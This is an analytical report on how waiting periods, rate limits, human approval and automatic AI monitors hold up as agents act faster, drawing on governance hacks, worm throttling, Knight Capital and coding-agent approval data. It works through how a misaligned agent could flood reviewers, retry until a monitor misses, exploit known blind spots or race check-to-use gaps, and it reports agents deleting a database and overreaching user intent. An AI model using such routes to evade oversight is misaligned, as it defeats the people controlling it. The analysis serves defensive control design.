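A waiting period prevents harm only if someone examines the request, recognizes that it is dangerous, and can cancel it, because the action goes ahead by default. Suppose people examine 90% of requests, recognize half of the harmful ones they examine, and can always cancel. The waiting period then prevents 45% of harmful requests at every speed v, so it is speed-invariant but still lets most harmful requests through.

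At Beanstalk, people saw the proposal but did not recognize it as an attack. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the attacker disguised it as a donation to Ukraine. The developers said afterwards that they had thought it "very strange" but had not known an attack was in progress.

Feichtinger and colleagues describe other cases in which the result depended on how closely people paid attention. At Synthetify, an attacker submitted more than 20 test proposals over two months, each with a seven-day voting period, and nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023 the attacker hid the theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed. A month-long voting period would have made no difference. Members of Tornado Cash did vote on a malicious proposal in May 2023, but they approved it because it looked like one they had accepted before.

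Indexed Finance did better, but only barely. In November 2023, one of its founders noticed a hostile proposal and called on members to vote it down, which they narrowly did. Six days later, a second attacker had bought too many votes to be outvoted. Members could still prevent the theft by making the money permanently inaccessible to everyone, and the attacker settled for about $10,000. The waiting period made both defenses possible, but the survey attributes the first partly to luck, because the first attacker had bought too few votes.

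Attention is scarce in these organizations. In the 26 that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, holders voted with an average of only 5% of all tokens. A fast adversary can strain that attention further by submitting more requests than reviewers can examine. Suppose a reviewer can examine 50 requests a day, and an agent submits 50 a day at v = 1. At v = 100, the agent submits 5,000 a day, and the reviewer can examine only 1% of them. The waiting period is then speed-dependent, unless a rate limit on requests keeps them within the reviewer's capacity.

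### Throttling worms

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed a rate limit as an automatic defense against programs that spread "far faster than human-mediated responses". An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly connects to machines it has contacted recently. A limit on connections to new machines should therefore slow a worm far more than it slows a user.

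In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) built a rate limit for network connections. It lets a machine connect freely to the last five machines it has contacted. Attempts to reach any other machine go into a queue, and the throttle releases one per second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all new connections. They tested it against two real worms, Nimda and Slammer, and a harmless test worm whose speed they could adjust.

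| Worm | Connections attempted per second | Time until stopped | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

The fastest worms were the easiest to stop. A worm that attempts s new connections a second fills the queue in about 100 / (s − 1) seconds. At two a second, this takes 100 seconds, during which about 100 connections get through. At one a second, the queue never fills and the worm can contact 86,400 new machines a day. The fastest worms were stopped sooner than this formula predicts from their average rates, perhaps because they sent their connections in bursts.

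The rate limit still applies to a worm slow enough to avoid the block. Each machine infected with Slammer sent about 4,000 probes a second, and the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. If every machine had limited the worm to one probe a second, doubling would have taken around 4,000 times as long, or about nine and a half hours. Many sites installed filters within an hour, which would have been well before the first doubling.

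That calculation assumes a throttle on every machine. Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 machines, repeating each test ten times. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines reduced the worm's traffic but did not slow the infection. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda infected only about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it could not spread. A throttle limits what leaves a machine, so it protects the machine's neighbors and not the machine itself. An owner who installs one benefits little unless nearly everyone else installs one too.

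### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also cap how much data leaves its network. Suppose a misaligned agent tries to copy out an AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. At one byte each, the parameters take up a terabyte. A connection that carries a gigabit per second can send them in about two and a quarter hours. With a cap of one gigabyte an hour, the transfer takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, even on a faster connection. A company that responds in 12 hours loses 12 gigabytes, or 1.2% of the model.

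The cap works well here because the file is enormous and most of it is useless without the rest. The same cap barely protects small secrets. A 128-bit key (16 bytes) would take far less than a second to send out, and a list of a million customers, at 100 bytes each, would take six minutes. The company needs to limit access to data like this, because any cap low enough to protect it would also block ordinary email.

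Feichtinger and colleagues describe a proposal by Eyal and Sirer that combines a cap with a waiting period. A smart contract would hold every outgoing payment for a day, for example, and automatically reverse payments that broke a fixed rule, such as a limit on total outflow. No one would need to monitor payments during the wait, but the safeguard would work only if someone had written the right rule beforehand, which Feichtinger and colleagues note is hard.

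### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of machines acting faster than their supervisors could respond comes from electronic trading. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, began sending unintended orders. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the fault to a technician who had not copied new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after Knight had filled its customers' orders.

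While trying to fill 212 small orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. These positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for each second of the fault.

Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but were slow to stop it. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing when the market opened at 9:30. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error, starting at 8:01, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too.

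Knight also had a suitable limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring tool relied on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, too fast for even a perfectly attentive supervisor with a stop button to enforce the limit. An automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within the first second. If the losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have cut them to roughly $140,000.

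The SEC already required automatic limits. It adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of the rule applied from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block likely errors, such as duplicate orders or orders with an unreasonable price or size.

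Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it fixed only the system involved. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The case is strong evidence of how much a missing automatic limit can cost and how easily a company can believe it has one, but it doesn't show how well the rule works at firms that follow it.

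US exchanges also halt trading across the whole market when share indices fall by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, a rule that dates from after the 1987 crash, according to *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026), a paper on similar mechanisms for blockchains. A halt stops fast and slow traders alike, which gives people time to decide what to do before computers resume trading. Market-wide halts did not help with Knight's error, which pushed some shares up and others down without moving the whole market. Price bands for individual shares suit that kind of error better, since 37 of the stocks Knight traded moved by more than 10%. It is hard to establish whether halts calm a crash, because nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one.

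### Rate limits on blockchain bridges

A rate limit can reduce losses from deliberate theft, as the Ronin cryptocurrency bridge illustrates. The bridge lost more than $600 million in March 2022. On 6 August 2024, after a faulty upgrade, outsiders were again able to withdraw money without proper approval. They took about $12 million of the more than $850 million that the bridge held, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). They withdrew the maximum allowed in one transaction for each of two currencies, and the bridge's operators paused it about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal. The operators said that the limit had prevented further damage.

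This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limit applied to each transaction and the outsiders made only two. Fewer than 90 withdrawals of $9.8 million, the size of the first, would have emptied the bridge. If no other limit applied, someone making one every 25 seconds could have emptied it before the pause. The outsiders also returned the money and received a $500,000 reward, so they may never have wanted to take more.

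Ahmadvand and colleagues replayed 72 bridge hacks from 2021 to 2026, which cost $3.52 billion, in a model that added a rate limit and an emergency stop at every place where money could leave. The modeled losses fell to $123 million. This assumes that operators would have used the stop in time, which real operators sometimes do. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), Cork Protocol, a blockchain project attacked in May 2025, paused its remaining markets within roughly an hour. The attacker had already emptied the targeted market, so the pause could protect only what was left.

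The bound also disappears if the adversary can change the limit. On 1 April 2026, an attacker took administrative control of Drift, a trading platform, and relaxed its withdrawal limits. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) counts 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, totalling about $285 million. Drift had no waiting period for administrative changes. The analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said the decision to do without one had "eliminated the protocol's last line of defense".

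A rate limit needs a waiting period for changes to the limit itself. In four of the seven bridge hacks whose timing Ahmadvand and colleagues could establish, the theft came within an hour of a change such as a new owner or a new set of approvers. They treat a delay of less than an hour as a fatal weakness if control of the bridge is also weak, and give their best rating to a delay of 48 hours. They acknowledge that such cut-offs are matters of judgment.

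### Many accounts, small steps and patience

A rate limit has to apply to the thing that needs protection, because an adversary may be able to multiply everything else. If a company caps each agent at $500 an hour and runs 1,000 agents, together they can misdirect $6 million in 12 hours. Applying the same $500 cap to the bank account they all pay from would limit the loss to $6,000. Limits on votes and proposals can have the same problem. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that many blockchain organizations allow each account only one active proposal, which does not stop a person with several accounts from having several proposals active at once.

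Thresholds create a similar gap. If payments over $1,000 have to wait a day but smaller ones go through at once, an agent can misdirect $90,000 without waiting by making a hundred payments of $900. Capping the daily total of payments that skip the wait closes the gap, and unlike a lower threshold, it doesn't delay every small bill.

Rate limits suit harms that build up over many actions, such as theft in installments or the spread of a worm. A waiting period is the better choice when one action can do all the harm. For example, the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one command, so a limit of one command an hour would not have prevented the loss.

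A patient adversary can stay below any rate limit and keep going. Its activity looks normal, so detection may take far longer than the plan assumes. In the breach reports that Farhang and Grossklags studied, victims took an average of 198 days to discover a breach. An agent limited to $500 an hour could misdirect almost $2.4 million in that time. Adding a cap of $2,000 a week would reduce this to about $57,000. Speed doesn't help such an adversary, and the defender can reduce the loss only by lowering the long-term cap or finding the theft sooner.

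Waiting periods also do little to deter a patient attacker. Drift's attacker began preparing at least three weeks before the theft, and when the platform changed its group of approvers, the attacker obtained new approvals within days. A two-day delay would not have discouraged an attacker this patient. It would have made the takeover visible for two days before it took effect, but that helps only if someone is monitoring the platform.

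### Emergency exceptions

Organizations that impose a waiting period usually find that they sometimes need to act sooner. If they allow an exception, anyone who can invoke it has to wait only as long as the exception requires. Beanstalk created its emergency procedure to install urgent repairs, and the attacker used it.

One solution is to make stopping fast and everything else slow. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* describes how Liquid, another blockchain project, gave its core team a switch that lets one person halt trading within 5 to 15 minutes. Aave's guardians can pause its markets but hold that power only for a limited time. Someone who misuses a stop can interrupt the service but can't take the money, so Ahmadvand and colleagues recommend keeping the keys that stop a bridge separate from the keys that move its assets.

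Some emergencies require changing a program, not just stopping it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a two-day wait for the repair leaves the program either exposed or shut down for two days. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that slow decisions can put an organization at risk.

### Slower work

Unlike a waiting period, a rate limit doesn't slow legitimate work until the work reaches the cap. Twycross and Williamson's colleagues used the throttle on their own machines and reported no problems, and none of the legitimate traffic in the researchers' simulations looked like a worm. These were preliminary tests on 2003 networks, and the throttle would slow a program that has to contact many new machines quickly, such as one that indexes web pages.

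A waiting period delays every request, although many requests can wait at the same time. It slows work most when each step depends on the one before. Ten such steps, each with a one-day wait, take at least ten days, even if an agent could do the work in a minute. A company would therefore reserve waiting periods for a few consequential actions, such as deleting backups, changing permissions or raising a rate limit.

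Both safeguards become more burdensome as agents get faster. An agent that legitimately spends $500 an hour at v = 1 could do a hundred times as much useful work at v = 100, but a cap of $500 an hour would hold it to the old pace. If the company raises the cap to $50,000 an hour, the most it could lose in 12 hours rises from $6,000 to $600,000. To keep the maximum loss at $6,000, the company would have to cut its response time from 12 hours to about seven minutes.

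## Approval before an action takes effect

Under *blocking review*, an action cannot take effect until a reviewer approves it, whereas with a waiting period it goes ahead unless someone cancels it. If Railway had required a person's approval before deleting PocketOS's database, it would not have mattered that the deletion took only nine seconds.

Under blocking review, an agent's action takes effect only after a reviewer approves it, so acting faster doesn't let the agent bypass review. But a faster agent can send more requests than the reviewer can keep up with, and the reviewer must then let them pile up or give each one less attention. Whether blocking review is speed-invariant therefore depends on how reviewers respond to the heavier load.

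### The reviewer's queue

Suppose a reviewer needs a minute on average to judge a request, and so can handle 60 an hour, while agents send 50 an hour. The reviewer is idle a sixth of the time, but requests still have to wait, because they sometimes arrive close together and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI-assisted work with a standard formula from queueing theory:

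mean wait before review = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

Here m is the mean review time, ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. In the example, m is one minute and ρ is 50/60. If review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long, then c² = 1 and the mean wait is five minutes, or six including the review itself.

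| Speed factor v | Requests per hour | Mean time from request to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6 minutes |
| 1.1 | 55 | 12 minutes |
| 1.18 | 59 | 1 hour |
| 1.2 or more | 60 or more | grows without limit |

In the model, requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and a single reviewer handles them in order without taking breaks, tiring or rushing. Under these assumptions, agents that become 18% faster wait ten times as long. At v = 2 they send 100 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 40 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 320 requests are waiting, which is more than five hours of work. At v = 100 the backlog grows by 4,940 an hour.

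The delay also depends on how much review times vary. With 59 requests an hour and an average review time of one minute, the mean time to a decision would be about half an hour if every review took the same time, and about two and a half hours if review times had a standard deviation of two minutes.

A backlog can grow without limit only if agents carry on working and send more requests while earlier ones are waiting, or if the number of copies keeps growing. An agent that waits for a decision after each request never has more than one in the queue. If it works for ten minutes between requests at v = 1, it sends about 5.5 an hour, and at v = 100 about 55. At the higher speed, it takes up nearly all of the reviewer's time but builds no backlog. A hundred such agents can have at most a hundred requests waiting.

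### Delay or careless approval

A reviewer who gives every request a full minute makes at most 60 decisions an hour at any v, and so acts as a rate limit. The protection is as good at v = 100 as at v = 1, but at v = 100 the agents get answers to only 1.2% of their requests.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, would make that limit an explicit rule. Each submitter gets an allowance, and anything beyond it goes through a separate route that adds a cost to every submission. It also shows that if demand grows at a steady rate, the share that reaches reviewers must shrink towards zero at the same rate, or the backlog grows without limit. The separate route needs enough capacity to keep a second queue from forming in front of it.

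Delay can cause harm, for example when a request to repair a failing server is behind 320 others. It also removes much of the reason for using fast agents, so a company will be tempted to speed up the reviews. To keep up at v = 2, the reviewer has to decide in less than 36 seconds on average. At v = 100, the limit is 0.72 seconds, which is too short for anyone to judge a request.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a sensible reviewer checks less thoroughly under these conditions. In their model, time spent on one item delays everything behind it. As the queue lengthens, the best policy for reducing total delay is to let more low-risk and medium-risk items through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. The model is about productivity, and in it an error that gets through only creates more work later. A reviewer who applied the same policy to a misaligned agent might let through an action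 whose damage nobody could repair.

### How carefully people approve

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from answering a long series of approval requests. Most of the data on it comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

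A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they can clearly say no. A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

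The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval in its own product. The 13.6% figure is probably lower than it would be for people guarding a system they care about. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little to lose throughout.

People did much better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They saw few requests, all in plain language, and more than a third were bad, whereas bad requests are rare with a coding agent. Even so, they spent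 only about eight seconds on each decision. Approving an overreaching action was not always a mistake, because some actions, such as adding $12 travel insurance, were a matter of taste.

In another group, an AI model selected which actions to refer to the participants. It referred all seven of the excessive ones, but the participants still approved 46% of those.

Evidence from medicine covers much longer use. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who together received about 1.27 million software reminders over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated earlier ones. The number of patients a clinician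 saw made no measurable difference, and responses to new reminders did not decline over time.

The study is observational, and ignoring a reminder is a different mistake from approving a dangerous command. Still, the study suggests that a company should worry more about how many requests each task produces and how repetitive they are than about the length of the reviewer's workday.

More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. The reviewers ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks while their confidence stayed about the same, so a manager could not have used their confidence to tell which reviews to trust.

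*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

### Fewer requests

A company can reduce reviewers' load by having the agent ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that running Claude Code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks only to reach something outside it. In the queue example, an 84% cut would reduce 50 requests an hour to eight, and the backlog would start to grow without limit at v = 7.5 instead of v = 1.2.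 An access limit, which is speed-invariant, therefore lets blocking review keep up at higher speeds.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to estimate how many actions a company should send to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. An AI model scored 125 coding actions for risk, and the simulation sent those above a threshold to the reviewer.

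| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending every action for review is less safe than sending about two thirds. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet measured how performance declines with workload in people who review agents. The simulation also shows that a misaligned agent could overload the reviewer on purpose. Sending fewer routine actions for review lets the reviewer handle more of these deliberate requests, but not an unlimited number.

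People do not always answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They blocked less than the people who judged every action separately.

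Companies can measure whether their reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting requests known to be bad and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. At v = 100, the queue in the example would need at least 84 reviewers.

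Some users rely less on approving actions in advance and more on watching the agent work. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. That may be a better use of their attention at today's speeds, but unlike required approval, which blocks an action however fast the agent works, an interruption fails if the agent causes harm before the user can step in.

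### Monitors that decide before the action

An automatic monitor can replace the human reviewer. If the action has to wait for the monitor's decision, the agent can't avoid the check by acting quickly, and a company can run more copies of the monitor as requests increase. If each check takes two seconds, three copies can handle the 5,000 requests an hour that would need 84 people.

Many monitors still review actions after they happen. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. In 30 minutes, an agent at v = 100 could do work that used to take 50 hours. OpenAI said a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they happened.

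Two commercial products already do this. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter judges each action that could do significant damage, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. If the agent has written a program, the monitor examines it before it runs, because a running program can act far faster than any language model can check. OpenAI added a similar feature to its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions crossing the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature changes the reviewer but not the sandbox. OpenAI says that Codex now stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees.

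Auto mode approves 99% of requests and people approve 97%, but neither rate is much evidence of how the reviewer would handle a dangerous request. When Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands as its 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of them, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It did less well on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

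### Halting at the first flag

A monitor that misses few harmful attempts can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If the monitor has a 1% chance of missing each attempt, independent of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through. A faster agent can make more attempts in the same period, so the monitor is speed-dependent even though no action takes effect before the monitor approves it.

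The defender can prevent this by halting the agent the first time the monitor flags it. The first harmful attempt then has a 1% chance of getting through and otherwise ends the agent's run. The table assumes that one successful attempt is enough to cause the harm.

| Harmful attempts the agent has time for | Chance of harm if the agent can try again | Chance of harm if the first flag halts it |
|---|---|---|
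| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |

The halt has to apply to every copy of the agent. If the system halts 100 copies separately, each gets its own first attempt, and the chance of harm is back to 63%. Even if one flag halts them all, there is a 10% chance that at least one of ten copies acting at the same moment succeeds. The agent must also stay halted until someone has found out what happened, because every careless restart gives it another attempt.

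When auto mode flags an action, it blocks the action and tells Claude to look for a safer way. It stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If misses were independent, an agent that made only harmful attempts would have a 3% chance of getting one past a monitor with a 1% miss rate before the third block. With only the limit of 20, the chance would be 18%. At the 17% miss rate from real sessions, these chances would be 43% and 98%.

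Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative. An agent with no harmful aim will usually give up or find an acceptable alternative. The same rule would be much too lenient for a misaligned agent. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

### The price in false alarms

Anthropic chose the lenient rule because of false alarms. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. If every block halted the agent, a harmless session of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of ending early, and one of 1,000 actions would almost certainly end early. The fast filter alone would miss fewer harmful actions but would constantly stop harmless work.

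| Monitor | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Average number of harmless actions per false halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 12 |
| Filter and slower check | 17% | 0.4% | 250 |

False halts also mean that agents again have to queue for a reviewer. Suppose an agent takes one checked action a minute at v = 1, and a person needs a minute to clear each false halt. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the agent halts about once every four hours, so one reviewer can handle about 250 agents. At v = 100, it halts every two and a half minutes, and the same reviewer can handle only about three. Halting at the first flag keeps the risk from rising with speed, but it still requires more human attention as speed increases.

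The reviewer who clears the halts is also likely to become careless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with these error rates raises about 48 false alarms for each genuine one. After dismissing that many, the reviewer has little reason to expect the next alarm to be genuine.

An automatic halt is most useful where false alarms are rare or stopping causes little disruption. MalwareTech advises isolating machines automatically when the alert is of a kind that is rarely wrong, such as one about stolen credentials, because a company can reconnect a computer but cannot undo a ransomware attack.

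### When misses share a cause

The 63% figure assumes that the monitor's misses are independent across attempts. Suppose instead that the monitor always misses one of 100 kinds of action and always catches the rest. An agent that picks one kind at random and repeats it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success. An agent that tries all 100 kinds is certain to find the one the monitor misses, and a faster agent finds it sooner. Halting the agent at the first flag ends this search after one wrong try. But an agent that already knows which kind the monitor misses succeeds on its first attempt, so halting doesn't stop it.

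Real monitors seem to have misses of this second sort. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It would probably make the same mistake if the agent tried again in the same session. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some actions never reached the monitor. A single miss rate is therefore only an average over the actions the testers chose.

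A second reviewer may also miss what the first one missed. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116, and the testers had refused only six of those. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers refused would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second AI monitor might catch more if it were a different model with different weaknesses, but a copy of the first might catch nothing new.

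Fixing a monitor's weaknesses can make it miss fewer attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

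Harm that builds up over many steps is harder to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, whose steps could each look acceptable but lead to a result OpenAI would not have approved, so a monitor that judges one action at a time can miss every step. OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole course of its work and can pause a session so the user can examine it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses low in severity.

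### Can AI monitors match AI agents?

Supporters of AI monitoring argue that it removes the speed problem, because a defender with AI can work as fast as an attacker with AI. Hugging Face drew this lesson from the July 2026 intrusion. Its detection system, which used language models to sort security data, found the attack by connecting several signals. The company said its AI-assisted investigation let it "match the adversary's speed". The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safety rules did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises other defenders to have one ready before an incident.

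Because that investigation came after the attackers had gained access, it is weak evidence that AI can win the race to prevent harm.

Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, doubts that AI defenders can keep up with AI attackers. An attacker's AI needs only one route to its goal, and it can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. A defender's AI has to sort through far more data to work out where the intruder is and what it has taken. It must then choose a response that does not disrupt the business and check that it worked. Containment remains slow even when the analysis is instant, as the earlier comparison with breakout times showed. Hutchins adds that attackers seldom use AI, so nobody knows how AI defenders would do against them.

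flyingpenguin disputes that last claim. It points to session logs, published in June 2026, of an amateur who used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies. It also mentions a state-backed campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, while noting that nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed it. The Hugging Face intrusion is a further example, and the result there was mixed. AI-driven attacks are evidently real, though none of this establishes how common they are.

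Hutchins's other objections are strong against a defender who has to search a network for an intruder, but they apply much less to a monitor that approves each action in advance. Such a monitor is given the agent and the action to judge, and if it blocks the action, there is nothing to contain. It can still fail by approving a harmful action or because an action never reaches it. It loses some of its advantage when it has to follow days of an agent's work, because it then has far more to read. But the company can make the agent wait while the monitor reads, whereas a defender cannot make an intruder wait.

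## Fixed safeguards that turn out to depend on speed

Whether a safeguard is speed-invariant depends on how a company builds and maintains it, as well as on the rule it enforces. A rule that nobody may delete the customer database without the maintenance key gives a faster agent no advantage by itself. But the software that enforces the rule checks keys at particular moments, issues credentials that last for a particular time, and probably has flaws that nobody has found yet. Any of these can create a race that a faster agent is more likely to win, so a safeguard can fail against a fast enough adversary even if its rule is speed-invariant.

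### The gap between check and use

Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's request to pay a $400 invoice from a known supplier. Two seconds later, the payment program reopens the invoice record and pays whatever account it now lists. If someone has changed the account number since the approval, the company pays a stranger. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The safeguard depends on speed because an adversary has to make the change between the check and the use.

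Such gaps can cause harm without any adversary. In October 2025, an automated system at Amazon Web Services applied a plan for directing internet traffic after newer plans had replaced it. This deleted the addresses of a major database service and caused widespread failures.

These gaps are common in AI agents' work. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two actions. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it could not have changed. In the messaging tasks, the two steps were 1.70 seconds apart on average, mostly because the model was interpreting the first result. Combining the steps into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

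Suppose an adversary waits for the check and then needs 30 seconds at v = 1 to change the record. It succeeds once v exceeds about 18 if the gap is 1.70 seconds, or about 430 if the gap is 0.07 seconds. The combined tool is a large improvement, but the safeguard still depends on speed. An adversary that can predict when the check will happen can start early and succeed at lower speeds than these.

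A defense that only makes the race harder to win can also fail against a more ingenious attacker. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov and Johnson defeated a probabilistic defense against this kind of flaw in Unix systems, and then a stronger, randomized version. They concluded that programs with special privileges should never use the separate check.

The fix is to make the check and the use a single step, so that nothing can change in between. The payment program could lock the invoice record, compare it with what the reviewer approved, make the payment, and only then unlock it. If the reviewer is approving a program instead of a payment, they can digitally sign its exact contents. The server then has to run the same copy whose signature it checked, because fetching the program again could return a different version.

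This remedy requires control over whatever the program checks. A browser agent can't lock someone else's website. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments with ten open-source browser agents and many real sites, in which pages could change between an agent's plan and its action. The company also has to find the gaps, and Lilienthal and Hong's automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that their agent planned.

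### Access that outlives its withdrawal

A company checks an agent's rights when it issues a token. Many servers then accept the token until it expires, as long as its signature is valid, without checking with the issuing system whether the company has since withdrawn the agent's access. This is another gap between check and use, but this one can last for hours.

The exposure is longest if the company withdraws access just after issuing a token. The table assumes a harm that takes ten hours at v = 1, and the last two columns give the highest v at which withdrawing access still prevents it.

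| Token lifetime | Longest exposure after withdrawal | Work possible in that time at v = 100, in ordinary-speed time | Highest v if the company withdraws access at once | Highest v if the company takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 hours | 100 days | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| One hour | 1 hour | 100 hours | 10 | 5 |
| Five minutes | 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 120 | 9.2 |

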